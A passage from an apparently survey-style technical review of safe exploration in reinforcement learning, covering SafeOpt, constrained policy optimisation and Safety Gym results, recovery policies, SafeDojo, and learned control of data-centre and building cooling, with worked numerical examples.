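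SafeOpt provably tests only safe settings, with a probability the user chooses in advance. After a finite number of tests, it also finds a setting within a chosen tolerance of the best one it can reach through a series of certified steps.

SafeOpt was also tested on recordings of spinal stimulation in injured rats, where a bad electrode configuration can cause pain. It explored much of the reachable set and rarely chose a configuration below the safety threshold, while an optimiser with no safety rule soon chose one.

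### Thirty flights

Berkenkamp, Schoellig and Krause (2015), in *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes*, applied the method to a real quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0. They tuned the controller for one horizontal direction, while separate controllers held the drone steady in the others. This controller commands a tilt equal to one gain times the distance from the target plus a second gain times the speed, and badly chosen gains make the drone unstable.

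In each test the drone had five seconds to move one metre, and the score combined its position error, its movement and the size of the commands. The team searched a grid of 10,000 gain combinations between −0.6 and 0.1, deliberately including positive gains that were certain to cause a crash. They started at (−0.4, −0.4), where the drone was stable but responded too slowly to perform well. Lowering the gains further would have made it unstable. They set the safety threshold a little below the starting performance, because a threshold equal to that performance would leave no margin for certifying neighbouring gain combinations as safe.

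They also changed the certification rule. The smoothness bound L is another number the user has to guess, so they dropped it and certified any setting whose own lower bound, two standard deviations below the estimate, was above the threshold. Smoothness still enters through the Gaussian process, which they configured on the assumption that changing a gain by 0.05 to 0.1 could lead to very different performance. This kept the early steps short.

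The first three tests stayed close to the starting gains. Later tests spread out across the safe region, and the last ones clustered around the best gains. After 30 tests, or two and a half minutes of measured flight, the drone made the one-metre move quickly and smoothly. No test had fallen below the threshold. A standard optimiser would have begun at (0.1, 0.1), where uncertainty was greatest, and made the drone unstable on its first flight.

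By the rule of three, 30 clean tests are weak evidence on their own, so the case for the method depends on the theory. But the experiment used bounds of two standard deviations, a sensible engineering choice that the proof by Sui and colleagues doesn't cover. For 30 tests, the drone's noise settings and a 5% chance of failure, their formula gives bounds hundreds of standard deviations from the estimate. With bounds that wide, no neighbour would ever have qualified, and the drone would have stayed at its starting gains.

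The threshold also applies to the score for a whole flight. An unstable drone scores badly over five seconds, so the score is a reasonable test of stability. It doesn't measure how close the drone passes to a wall, so keeping a safe distance would need a separate constraint. Berkenkamp and colleagues note that the algorithm can be extended to handle such constraints.

### Where the guarantee gives out

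A wrong smoothness assumption is the most dangerous failure because the algorithm can act on it before any data contradict it. In the worked example, SafeOpt would certify a gain of 1.3 and test it. If performance can actually fall by 2 per unit of gain, it could be as low as 0.2 there, well below the threshold of 0.5. Assuming a steeper slope is safer but slower, because with L = 2 the first certified range shrinks to between 0.85 and 1.15. Berkenkamp and colleagues recommend assuming a steeper slope and accepting more tests. *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes* criticises most existing methods because their smoothness assumptions add a critical parameter.

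This approach needs a safe starting point to extend from. Without one, the first test could be unsafe. For the quadrotor, someone had to find stable gains beforehand.

Safe settings can also form separate regions. Suppose gains up to 1.5 are safe, gains from 1.5 to 2.0 cause crashes, and gains from 2.0 to 2.5 are safe and work best. If SafeOpt starts in the lower region, it will find the best gain there and stop, because reaching the higher region would require certifying the unsafe gains in between. *GoSafe* (2021) extends SafeOpt and aims to find the global optimum.

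For robots that learn with neural networks, the most important limit is the number of settings, because the guarantee works by comparing them one at a time. The drone's grid had 100 values for each of two gains. Ten gains at the same resolution would give 10^20 combinations, which is too many to compare this way, and a network may have millions of weights.

### Why the safe region and the model grow together

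Newer methods avoid this problem by learning a model of the machine instead of a score for each setting. The model predicts the next state from the current state and action. If it also estimates the uncertainty of its predictions, the system can check a new policy in simulation against all plausible outcomes.

But the model needs data, and the system may collect data only where it is safe. *On the Equilibrium between Feasible Zone and Uncertain Model in Safe Exploration* (Yang, Zheng and Li, 2026) analyses this mutual dependence. Its model assigns a set of possible next states to each combination of state and action. A *feasible zone* is a set of combinations from which the system can continue safely forever, because every possible next state obeys the constraints and has at least one action that forms another combination in the zone. Larger sets of possible next states make the zone smaller,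 because one unsafe possibility is enough to exclude a combination.

Suppose a robot is 0.7 m from a ledge. A push of strength 1 might move it 0.2 to 0.8 m, so that push is outside the safe zone. A push of strength 0.5 is inside, and a test shows that it moves the robot 0.25 m. If the distance can change by at most 0.6 m per unit of strength, the stronger push can move the robot no more than 0.25 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.55 m. Provided the robot can stay put afterwards, the stronger push is now in the safe zone, even though nobody has tried it.

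Yang and colleagues prove that some assumption of this kind is unavoidable. Once a zone is as large as the current model allows, it can grow only if the model rules out a possible outcome for some action outside the zone. All the data come from inside the zone, so the model has to use them to draw conclusions about actions outside it, and continuity makes this possible.

Their algorithm alternates between computing the largest zone for the current model and removing every outcome that the data or the continuity assumption rules out. The zone never shrinks, and the model's uncertainty never grows. With a finite number of states and actions, the process reaches an equilibrium where neither the zone nor the model can improve the other. The zone may still be smaller than the truly safe region, and more safe data cannot enlarge it without stronger assumptions. Removing every excluded outcome exactly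 is computationally intractable in general, so the practical version uses an approximation. On classic control tasks, this version violated no constraints and reached equilibrium within a few iterations.

### From two gains to neural networks

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) applies the same idea to policies with many parameters. It learns a model of the system, along with the model's uncertainty, and allows a policy only if its expected harm, measured for example by the number of collisions, stays within a set limit under the worst plausible model. In an initial phase, it disregards the task reward and picks the allowed policies whose outcomes are most uncertain. This reduces the model's uncertainty, which allows more policies. It then switches to earning reward.

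The theorem assumes a safe starting policy and dynamics that a Gaussian process can represent, with known limits on their complexity. It guarantees, with high probability, that the expected cost stays within budget in every episode and that, after enough episodes, the policy is close to the best one reachable through safe expansion. The number of episodes needed can be very large because the bound contains the sixth power of the episode length, so doubling the length multiplies that term by 64.

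On simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, ActSafe did not violate the safety constraints in ten episodes of exploration. A version that used only the model's average prediction, ignoring its uncertainty, violated them. ActSafe's caution lowered its final reward. To train simulated robots from camera images, ActSafe used an ensemble of neural networks instead of the Gaussian process and measured uncertainty by how much the networks disagreed. It broke the limits far less than earlier methods, but only after a warm-up of 200,000 steps in which safety did not count, because freshly initialised networks cannot yet predict danger. The results include no test on a physical robot.

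*Safe Exploration via Policy Priors* (Wendl, As and colleagues, 2026) brings back the backup policy of Hans and colleagues. Its algorithm, SOOPER, starts with a cautious policy trained in a simulator or on recorded data. Before each action, it adds the safety cost so far to a pessimistic estimate of the further cost if the system took the action and the cautious policy then took over. Suppose the budget is 10 and the cost so far is 4. If the estimate is 5, the total is 9 and the new policy may act, but if the estimate is 7, the total is 11 and the cautious policy takes control.

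The new policy trains in the learned model, where an episode ends as soon as the cautious policy would have taken over. The new policy then receives a low estimate of the reward the cautious policy would have earned from there. This favors routes that are safe and better than the cautious policy's. A bonus for visiting uncertain states also encourages exploration.

Wendl and colleagues prove that, with high probability, the expected cost stays within budget in every episode. They also prove that total regret grows more slowly than the number of episodes, so the average regret per episode shrinks towards zero. ActSafe's theorem allows arbitrarily poor performance during exploration, which would be hard to accept in a machine that has to work while it learns.

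SOOPER stayed within the limits on all five simulated tasks in which the true physics differed from the physics used to train the cautious policy. The team also trained it on a real remote-controlled race car, which received commands 60 times a second and had to reach a goal behind three tyres. Over five training runs on the car, SOOPER earned about twice the reward of the cautious policy and satisfied the constraint throughout.

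Finding the worst of infinitely many plausible models is generally intractable, so ActSafe's practical version relies on approximations and SOOPER adds a penalty for uncertainty. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) instead draws a finite number of models at random and requires the policy to stay within budget, with some margin, in every one of them. If the sample is large enough, at least one model is probably close to the truth, so a policy that is safe in all of them is safe on the real machine.

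The method, SBSRL, also requires each policy to encounter a minimum amount of uncertainty. If the policy with the highest reward already meets this requirement, the system needs no extra exploration. Training stops when no safe policy can meet it, because there is little left to learn. Vignola and colleagues prove that the expected cost stays within its limit in every episode with high probability, and that training ends after a finite number of episodes with a nearly optimal policy.

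The number of models needed for the proof is roughly

M ≈ ln(1/δ) × e^(dK),

where δ is the allowed chance that no sampled model is close enough, d is the number of state variables and K measures how unlikely a random model is to match the true one in a single variable. With δ = 0.05, d = 4 and K = 5, that is about 1.5 billion models. The researchers acknowledge that the bound can be very large and report that far fewer samples are enough in practice.

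In simulated pendulum and cart-pole tasks, SBSRL stayed within the limits throughout training, while a version that checked only the average model broke them in both tasks. SBSRL was also tested on a real race car like SOOPER's, using an ensemble of neural networks and starting from recorded drives. The limit there was on the kinetic energy lost in collisions with the obstacle. SBSRL stayed within it and improved on the initial policy over three training runs. A version that averaged the networks' estimates of this energy loss, instead of enforcing the limit on each estimate, lost more energy in collisions.

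These methods are not limited to a handful of parameters, and the car experiments are good evidence that the approach can work on fast hardware. But each method still needs a safe start and a model that estimates its own uncertainty accurately. If the simulator behind SOOPER's cautious policy differs from the real car by more than its designers assumed, that backup policy may be unsafe. Separate safe regions also remain a problem, because SBSRL's optimality result covers only policies connected to the starting ones by an unbroken path of safe policies.

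The meaning of "safe" has also changed. Hans and colleagues count a single fatal transition as a failure. The theorems for ActSafe, SOOPER and SBSRL limit the *expected* cost of an episode, so an individual episode may exceed the budget. This guarantee is adequate for a model car that bumps into tyres, but not where one collision could kill someone.

### Learning the safety filter

A safety filter is a better fit for a rule that must hold at every step. Engineers usually design such filters by hand, and Yang and colleagues criticise these designs as too restrictive. Simple filters can also miss a state like the humming turbine's, where the damage comes three steps later. A one-step safety layer, for example, corrects an action by predicting only its immediate effect.

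*Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (Eisele, Frauenknecht and colleagues, 2026) instead trains the filter by reinforcement learning. Its system, Dyna-SAuR, learns a model of the machine from some initial data and then trains the filter in that model. The filter receives a point for every step that avoids both failure and situations where the model is uncertain, and a large penalty as soon as it enters either. In each state, it divides the possible actions into an allowed and a forbidden side, and replaces any forbidden action the policy proposes with the closest allowed one. A further term in the training favours filters that forbid as little as possible.

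The policy then collects real data with this filter in place. The data improve the model, so the next filter can allow more. This is the same loop that Yang and colleagues describe, but without their proof that the region is safe.

The team tested Dyna-SAuR in simulation on a cart that has to reach a goal while balancing a pole, and on a two-legged walker with 17 state variables. It had at least 100 times fewer failures during training than the comparison methods, and at most one per run on the cart. Among the methods designed for safety, it performed best on the cart and about as well as the best of the others on the walker. A learner that ignored safety got more reward on both tasks.

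The failure counts begin after the initial data collection, so they exclude any falls in the data used to build the first model. On the cart, the region where the model was certain expanded far beyond the starting data and reached the goal. It expanded much less on the walker, which performed well early on but then stopped improving. Eisele and colleagues see this as a limitation of their method, which does not yet expand the region efficiently when there are many state variables.

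## Limiting expected harm during training: the Safety Gym experiments

Training without a certified safe region is less demanding than enlarging one. A neural network learns by ordinary trial and error while the algorithm counts the harm the network does and adjusts the training to keep average harm below a limit.

### A separate account for harm

The standard formulation is the *constrained Markov decision process*. It takes the states, actions and rewards of ordinary reinforcement learning and adds a *cost*, a second score at each step that measures harm, and a limit d. The problem is then to

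maximise J_r(π) subject to J_c(π) ≤ d,

where J_r(π) is the expected return of the policy π and J_c(π) is its expected total cost per episode. If each step in which a robot touches something fragile costs 1, then d = 25 allows an average of 25 such steps per episode.

A designer could instead subtract a penalty from the reward for every contact. OpenAI's *Safety Gym* (2019) illustrates the drawback with a car that earns money for each trip and pays a fine for each collision. If the fares are high enough, the car earns more by driving recklessly. The designer may know what collision rate is tolerable, but has to run the training to find out which fine produces it. With a constraint, the designer sets the tolerable rate and leaves the algorithm to find the fine that achieves it.

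The right penalty can be hard to find. In *Constrained Policy Optimization* (2017), Achiam, Held and colleagues rewarded a simulated four-legged robot for running in a circle wider than the area it had to stay inside. With a penalty of 1 per unit of cost, the robot incurred very high costs. With a penalty of 5, it kept costs low but never learned to earn any reward.

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, add that a cost for hitting people could carry over from one task to the next, whereas a reward for assembling one product is of little use for another. They also discuss the objection that constraints only move the problem of specifying good behaviour, because someone has to write the cost function and can get it wrong. They reply, reasonably, that methods for learning rewards from human judgements can learn costs too. However,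 a constraint still protects only against the harms included in its cost function.

### How the fine adjusts itself

The *Lagrangian method* combines return and cost in one expression:

L(π, λ) = J_r(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d), with λ ≥ 0.

The multiplier λ is the penalty per unit of cost. Suppose that, for each policy, an opponent chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy's cost is above d, the opponent can push L towards minus infinity by raising λ indefinitely. If the cost is below d, the opponent's best choice is λ = 0, which makes L equal to the return. The policy that does best against this opponent therefore has the highest return of any policy within the limit, so it solves the original problem.

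With a neural network, the algorithm can only approach this solution in small steps. It improves the policy by ordinary reinforcement learning with the reward r − λc. The slope of L with respect to λ is −(J_c − d), so a downhill step of size α gives

λ ← max(0, λ + α(J_c − d)).

Suppose the cost limit d is 25, the step size α is 0.01, and the latest episodes have an average cost of 40. The multiplier rises by 0.01 × (40 − 25) = 0.15, for instance from 1.00 to 1.15. If the average cost later drops to 20, the multiplier falls by 0.05 per update.

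The penalty multiplier rises only after harm has occurred, and it can rise too far. Ten updates at a cost of 40 add 1.5 to the multiplier. Removing that increase takes 30 updates at a cost of 20, during which the policy is more cautious than it needs to be. *Responsive Safety in Reinforcement Learning by PID Lagrangian Methods* (2020) reports oscillating costs or overshoot in most Safety Gym environments. Its remedy is an added term proportional to the current violation, which drops to zero as soon as the cost returns to the limit.

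Constrained policy optimisation (CPO), developed by Achiam and colleagues, tries to prevent violations instead of reacting to them. Before each update, it uses the latest data to estimate how changing the policy would affect return and cost. It then picks the policy with the highest estimated return among those that meet the limit and lie within a small *trust region* around the current policy, where the estimates should be accurate. It computes the multiplier from scratch each time. If no policy in the trust region meets the limit, the update ignores reward and only reduces cost.

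The theory limits how far one update can overshoot:

J_c(new policy) ≤ d + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

Here δ is the size of the trust region, γ is the discount factor, and ε is the largest change in expected cost that the new policy's choice of action causes in any state. With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 0.1, the excess could reach 140. But if each step has a cost of at most 1, the total discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound doesn't exclude any possible total. The case for CPO in practice rested on experiments, where it kept costs close to the limit on several simulated tasks while a Lagrangian method often over- or under-corrected.

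### Five algorithms in a cluttered room

Safety Gym tested this result on harder problems. It has three simulated robots: Point, which slides and turns on a flat surface; Car, which has two driven wheels; and Doggo, which has four legs. Each robot has to reach a series of goals, press the highlighted button among several, or push a box to a target. Depending on the task, it must stay out of marked danger zones and avoid fragile vases, fixed pillars, wrong buttons and moving objects called gremlins. The three robots, three tasks and two obstacle densities make 18 environments. The layout changes randomly every episode, so a robot can't succeed by memorising a route.

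An episode lasts 1,000 steps, and each step with any unsafe contact adds 1 to its cost. Ray and colleagues set the cost limit at 25. They trained Point and Car for 10 million steps and Doggo for 100 million, with three runs per environment. They compared CPO with two common algorithms, PPO and TRPO, each in a plain version that ignored cost and a Lagrangian version. The table gives averages over all 18 environments, as a share of plain PPO's result.

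| Algorithm | Return at the end | Cost above the limit at the end | Cost per step over all of training |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |

The Lagrangian versions almost eliminated the excess cost but lost two-thirds or more of the return. The loss varied greatly between robots. TRPO-Lagrangian kept 57% of PPO's return with Point but only 5% with Doggo. Doggo could learn to walk well when cost didn't matter, so the difficulty was learning to walk and avoid obstacles at the same time.

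CPO's higher return is not an advantage, because it came from policies that broke the limit. With Doggo, CPO's excess cost was slightly higher than that of plain PPO, which had no constraint. OpenAI described the Lagrangian methods as "surprisingly better than CPO". The result is more credible because Achiam, who led the work on CPO, also co-authored the benchmark.

Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's failure to errors in its approximations, which they infer matter more in these harder environments. They also left out the original system's learned failure predictor, which had added a safety margin to the cost. This omission can't fully explain the failure, since CPO had stayed near its limit in 2017 even without the predictor. CPO probably also failed because it starts afresh at each update and can repeat the same error, whereas a Lagrangian multiplier keeps rising for as long as the measured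 cost is too high, whatever the cause. The researchers tuned every algorithm by hand and warn that none of the results shows the best an algorithm could do. Researchers still use CPO as a starting point for new methods, as in *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026).

### What "satisfying the constraint" can mean

When an algorithm is reported to satisfy its constraint, the claim often covers only the final policy. According to *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning* (2024), many benchmarks compare algorithms by the return and cost of that policy. An algorithm could therefore meet the standard even if the robot caused serious damage during training.

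Low total cost during training is a separate claim. Ray and colleagues assess it using the cost rate, which is the total cost of a training run divided by its number of steps. A limit of 25 per 1,000-step episode corresponds to a rate of 0.025. At that rate, a 10-million-step run would still contain 250,000 unsafe steps. Ray and colleagues acknowledge that the rate also does not show swings in cost. A run that alternates between episodes with costs of 0 and 50 has the same rate as one that stays at 25.

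Neither measure can show that no violation will occur. Suppose a policy avoids all contact in 97.5% of episodes but touches obstacles at every step in the other 2.5%. Its expected cost is 0.025 × 1,000 = 25, so it meets the limit. A designer could instead limit the probability of exceeding a budget, or the average cost of the worst few per cent of episodes. Either would rule out this policy but still allow some violations.

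Setting the cost limit d to zero would in principle forbid every violation, since costs can't be negative. But an algorithm that starts without knowing what is dangerous has to learn it. Ray and colleagues point out that standard methods that discard old data after each update must keep experiencing unsafe events to learn about them.

### A second policy that takes over

A system that keeps its records can use past accidents to predict new ones. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, train a *safety critic*, a value function for harm. It estimates the discounted probability that an action will lead to a violation:

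Q_risk(s, a) = c + (1 − c) × γ_risk × (expected Q_risk at the next step),

where c is 1 if the current state is already a violation and 0 otherwise. When the estimate for a proposed action exceeds a threshold, a *recovery policy* replaces the action with one that lowers the risk. The task policy learns only to earn reward, and the recovery policy learns only to avoid harm.

The discount γ_risk determines how early the recovery policy steps in. On a real robot, the discount was 0.55 and the threshold was 0.05. A collision that is certain to happen in five steps has a discounted risk of 0.55⁵ ≈ 0.0503, just enough to trigger a recovery. At six steps, the risk is 0.028, which is below the threshold.

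When the recovery policy replaces an action, the training data can omit what the task policy proposed. Suppose the task policy proposes moving left into a wall and the recovery policy moves right instead. If only the move to the right is recorded, the task policy isn't trained on the result of proposing "left" and may keep proposing it. Recovery RL therefore stores the proposed action with the actual result. Without this change, the system rarely completed its task.

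The robot was a da Vinci Research Kit, a surgical robot with delicate and expensive arms. It had to guide the tip of an arm to within 2 mm of a target, using overhead camera images, without touching 3D-printed obstacles. Beforehand, the team deliberately steered the arm towards the nearest obstacle from various positions. They recorded 6,000 steps, 649 of which included a violation. Over three training runs, Recovery RL achieved about three times as many successes per violation as the next best method. On six simulated tasks, it achieved 2 to 20 times as many.

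Most of the methods it beat in simulation used the same pretrained safety critic, but built it into a single policy's training objective, for example with a Lagrangian multiplier. This is good evidence for separating the two jobs. The violations on the real robot, however, occurred while the recovery policy was inactive, so the critic had failed to detect the danger. In the simulated maze and a task that involved lifting one block from among others, most violations occurred after the recovery policy had taken over, because it acted too late or too clumsily to prevent them.

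### Stepping in when the prediction is unreliable

A critic may give a low risk score to a situation unlike any in its training data. *SEVI* (Shithil and Liu, 2026) addresses this with a critic that outputs both a risk score and a measure of how little evidence supports it. A recovery policy takes over if either number is too high. On a robot, SEVI's single network took 2.6 milliseconds per decision, compared with about 8 milliseconds when several networks were used to estimate uncertainty.

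They also train the recovery policy entirely beforehand, because learning recovery by trial and error would require operating close to failure. In the real-robot test, an arm had to pick up a USB connector and plug it in without pressing too hard or entering forbidden areas above a motherboard. The recovery policy learned from 200 recordings of a person steering the arm back from near-failures. Each method trained in three three-hour sessions, and the final policies made 50 attempts each.

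| Method | Final success rate | Unsafe events per three-hour session |
|---|---|---|
| SERL, with no safety component | 71% | 56 |
| Penalty for violations | 70% | 37 |
| Recovery with an ordinary safety critic | 68% | 35 |
| SEVI, using predicted risk only | 66% | 32 |
| SEVI, using risk and uncertainty | 83% | 15 |

All three recovery versions used the same recovery policy, so their results differed because of when it took over. Adding uncertainty to SEVI's risk estimate cut unsafe events by about half and raised the success rate. In simulation, the gain over an ordinary critic was smaller, at 30% fewer unsafe events when removing a block from a stack and 13% fewer when fitting a nut onto a peg. Even the best real-robot result was one unsafe event every 12 minutes, and Shithil and Liu do not guarantee zero violations.

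### Moving the accidents into an imagined world

*SafeDojo* (June 2026) avoids real accidents during reinforcement learning by training a vision-language-action (VLA) model inside a video model instead of through real trials. The video model predicts what the camera would see after each action, on the same principle as a learned driving simulator. The policy proposes eight movements, and the video model generates a frame for each. One network assesses from the frames whether the task is succeeding. Another estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each step, using the video model's internal representation of the scene and the proposed movements.

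The cost of an imagined attempt is the average of its 16 highest contact probabilities, and a Lagrangian multiplier keeps the mean cost near a limit of 0.2. With a step size of 0.05, a mean cost of 0.3 raises the multiplier by only 0.005 per update. Training lasts 20 to 100 updates, so the results depend heavily on the multiplier's starting value. On one simulated task, the robot completed the task without a collision in 38% of attempts with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. The multiplier therefore only partly solves the problem of setting the penalty, because its starting value still has to be chosen well.

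In simulation, SafeDojo completed 53% of tasks without a collision. The next-best method, SafeVLA, which uses constrained reinforcement learning without a video model, completed 45%. With obstacles in positions absent from training, the two methods were nearly equal, at 49.6% and 49.5%.

The tests on real robot arms covered five tasks with a box in the way, with ten attempts at each. SafeDojo completed 38 of the 50 attempts, 35 of them without touching the box. SafeVLA completed 18 without contact. WoVR, which trains in a video model but has no safety constraint, completed 33, only 11 of them without contact. Ten attempts per task is a small sample, but the gap between WoVR's two figures shows how much success rates alone can leave out. Three of SafeDojo's completed attempts involved contact, so a policy that never caused a real accident during reinforcement learning can still cause one in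 use.

### Where the examples of harm come from

A predictor of harm needs examples of the harm it is meant to prevent. Recovery RL collects them by causing accidents deliberately, under supervision and in ways that do little damage. It may not need many. On the simulated block-lifting task, 363 of the 20,000 recorded steps involved violations, and Recovery RL still worked well with only 1,000 steps. If violations were equally common in the smaller set, it contained about 18. But staged accidents can differ from those a policy causes during normal operation, as Zhu and colleagues conceded about their staged packing failures.

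Simulated collisions cause no real damage, so SafeDojo could learn from 750 of them for each group of four tasks, along with 750 collision-free attempts. Adapting it to the real robots took 50 collision-free demonstrations per task and no unsafe real data. The labels recorded only whether contact occurred, so the predictor can't distinguish a light brush from a hard blow. Errors in the video model also build up over a long attempt, which makes the predictions of contact less reliable.

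SEVI's use of uncertainty partly makes up for missing examples, because the robot can back away from a situation without having seen it go wrong. When Shithil and Liu trained the critic on 10%, 50% and 100% of a set of recordings from one failure region, its uncertainty fell as the data grew, as it should. But the critic detected 82% of unsafe attempts at the USB task under familiar conditions and only 57% after the researchers added distracting objects and rearranged the cables. Training the critic also required examples of failure, and the researchers used 50 more failed attempts per task to set its thresholds.

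These approaches work best for harm that is easy to stage or simulate, such as a toppled block, and much less well for an injury to a person or the failure of a large industrial plant. For such harms, engineers have to specify the limits before learning begins, and the policy must stay within them even when it predicts that crossing them would cause no harm.

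## Learning within operating limits: cooling Google's data centres

Overheated servers slow down or break, so data-centre operators already set a maximum air temperature that the cooling system must keep to, whatever a learned policy predicts. Below that maximum, a better controller can save a lot of energy.

### Why the plant's own logs teach little

*Data center cooling using model-predictive control* (Lazic, Lu and colleagues, 2018) describes the cooling of a large Google server floor. Chillers and cooling towers send cold water to dozens of air handling units. Each unit draws in hot air from the servers, cools it with the water and blows it into the cold aisles, where the servers take in air. A controller sets each unit's fan speed and water valve opening. It has to keep the cold aisles below a maximum temperature and maintain a pressure difference that pushes air through the servers.

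Before the experiment, every unit had its own PID controller, a standard device that corrects deviations from a target. It kept the air leaving the unit a fixed number of degrees warmer than the water entering it. If that gap is 5 degrees, the logs show air at 23 °C when the water is at 18 °C, and 25 °C when the water is at 20 °C. The rule "air = water + 5" fits these records perfectly but leaves out the valve. A system that relied on this rule would close the valve to save water, because the rule predicts that the temperature wouldn't change. More logs don't help while the old controllers keep the same targets.

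### Three hours of small random changes

Lazic and colleagues therefore had the system experiment. Every 30 seconds it changed each fan speed and valve opening by a small random amount:

new setting = old setting + random change, kept between a minimum and a maximum.

The researchers took the minimum and maximum from settings used in the past. For a plant without such records, they suggest starting with a narrow range and widening it gradually. They also capped the size of each change, because abrupt changes can wear out the equipment. Because the changes are random, a valve sometimes opens when the water is warm and sometimes when it is cold, which makes it possible to separate the valve's effect from that of the water temperature.

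The system used these data to fit a linear model, which predicts the next temperatures and pressures as a weighted sum of the last five readings and settings, the water temperature and the servers' power use. To reduce the data needed, the model assumes that each sensor's reading depends only on nearby units and that parts of the floor with the same layout share the same weights. Data from a change at one unit can therefore improve predictions elsewhere.

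Using *model-predictive control*, the controller then chose settings based on the model's predictions. At each step, it searched for the sequence of future settings with the lowest predicted total penalty for missing the targets and for using fans and water. It carried out only the first step of the sequence, then took new readings and searched again, which limits the effect of prediction errors.

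The team ran the controller for about a day with each of three models, trained on different data. The costs below are in arbitrary units and cover only the periods when temperature and pressure were close to their targets.

| Training data | Share of readings close to target | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Three hours of random changes | 85.8% | 110.2 |
| One week of logs from the old controllers | 77.2% | 117.9 |
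| Three hours of always choosing the settings that looked best so far | 87.9% | 140.4 |

The week of logs contained 56 times as much data as the three hours of random changes but produced a worse controller. Conditions differed between the three days, but when Lazic and colleagues compared periods with similar water temperatures and server loads, the model trained on random changes still had the lowest cost. Choosing the apparently best settings from the start was the most expensive approach, because it included no deliberate exploration.

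The new controller cut the cost of cooling the floor by 6% when it had the same targets as the old controllers. Directly controlling the temperature in the cold aisles raised the saving to about 9%. These figures come from roughly a day of operation for each version. The old controllers were cheaper when both the water temperature and the server load were low.

The limits on each setting don't guarantee a safe temperature. All the fans could run near their permitted minimums at the same time, a combination that may never have occurred in past operation.

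### Correcting an action before it breaks a limit

Dalal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *Safe Exploration in Continuous Action Spaces*, apply the limit to the predicted result of an action. Their *safety layer* is a safety filter based on a simple prediction:

next temperature ≈ c + g·a.

Here c is the current temperature and a is the action, a list with one number for each control. The list g gives how many degrees one unit of each control changes the temperature. A neural network estimates g from the current state, so the same action can have different effects in different conditions.

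If the policy proposes action p and the limit is C, the layer looks for the action closest to p that satisfies c + g·a ≤ C. A proposal that already satisfies it goes through unchanged. Otherwise, the closest permitted action lies exactly on the limit, and the shortest route to it runs along g, because a step at right angles to g changes the action without changing the predicted temperature. The corrected action therefore has the form

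a = p − λg.

Substituting this into c + g·a = C gives

λ = (c + g·p − C) / (g·g).

Suppose the air is at 24 degrees, the limit is 25, and each unit of action, such as slowing a fan, adds 0.5 degrees. The policy proposes 3 units, which would bring the air to 25.5. Then λ = 0.5/0.25 = 2, and the corrected action is 3 − 2 × 0.5 = 2 units, which brings the air to exactly 25. With several controls, the correction is largest for those that affect the temperature most.

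The paper gives data-centre cooling as a motivating example but tests the layer only in simulation, on a ball and a spaceship that must stay within walls. With the layer, the learner never broke a limit in ten training runs on each of four tasks. Penalties in the reward did not prevent violations at any of the settings tried. However, the runs with the layer began only after the network for g had been trained on 1,000 episodes of random actions per task, and an episode ended early if it broke a limit. Dalal and colleagues expect that in a real plant a conservative backup controller would take over when a limit is broken, with the limit set low enough to leave a margin.

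They also found that accurate predictions don't guarantee a good safety layer. When they held one random action for a whole episode instead of drawing a new one at every step, the network predicted its data more accurately but the safety layer worked less well. As with the cooling logs, the data were easy to predict because they varied too little.

Heat, like the humming in the gas turbine, can build up until a one-step correction comes too late. Suppose the limit is 25 degrees, the air is at 24.5 and warming by 0.4 degrees per step, and full cooling can reduce that rate by only 0.1 at each step. The layer allows another step without extra cooling because the predicted temperature is 24.9. Even if full cooling starts then, the next reading is 25.2, which is over the limit. If full cooling had started at 24.4, the temperature would have risen to 24.7, 24.9 and finally 25.0. A margin of 0.6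 degrees is therefore enough here, but to choose it the designer has to know how slowly the plant responds. Filters trained to look further ahead, like the one in Dyna-SAuR, address this weakness.

The formula also assumes that at most one limit needs correcting at a time. In a plant with limits on both temperature and pressure, correcting the temperature could push the pressure out of range.

### Google's autonomous controller

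In 2016 DeepMind and Google introduced a system that recommended cooling settings for operators to apply by hand, but the operators found this too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes a successor that controls the cooling directly in several Google data centres. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors and uses neural networks to predict how possible actions would affect energy use and temperature. It then sends the best permitted action to the plant.

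An action has to pass several checks before it takes effect. The system discards actions if it has low confidence in its predictions about them, and checks the rest against safety limits that the operators set. The control system at the data centre then checks the chosen action against its own limits, so an error in the cloud software alone should not push the plant outside those limits.

Other safeguards operate while the system is in control. Monitoring software looks for violations and gradually moves the plant to a neutral state if it finds one. Operators can also take back control at any time, and the plant then returns to its ordinary rules.

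When autonomous control began, the plants used 12% less energy per unit of cooling than before. Nine months later the improvement was about 30%, and the training data had grown from roughly 12 million examples to more than 80 million. Gamble and Gao attribute the larger savings to the additional data. But they compared the system with past performance, not with ordinary control over the same period, so other changes at the sites could explain part of the improvement. They also deliberately kept the system within a narrow operating range, accepting smaller savings for greater safety.

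Discarding uncertain actions also limits exploration, and the announcement doesn't explain how the system dealt with this. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count the system as confirmed reinforcement learning without a public primary source showing that it was more than predictive control. The best evidence that it used reinforcement learning is a later DeepMind paper, which describes its own reinforcement learning algorithm as similar to the one in Google's data centres.

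### Live trials in two commercial buildings

In *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Luo, Paduraru and colleagues describe testing a system called BCOOLER with Trane Technologies, which makes building controls. The test sites were a university's chiller plant and a complex with shops, restaurants, flats and a clinic. Cooling demand in such buildings varies more than in a data centre, and BCOOLER had to coordinate several chillers.

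Every five minutes, it chose an action in four steps:

1. Generate up to 100,000 combinations of settings that satisfy all the limits on the controls.
2. Use ten neural networks to predict each combination's energy use and its effect on temperatures, flows and other measurements over the next 15 minutes.
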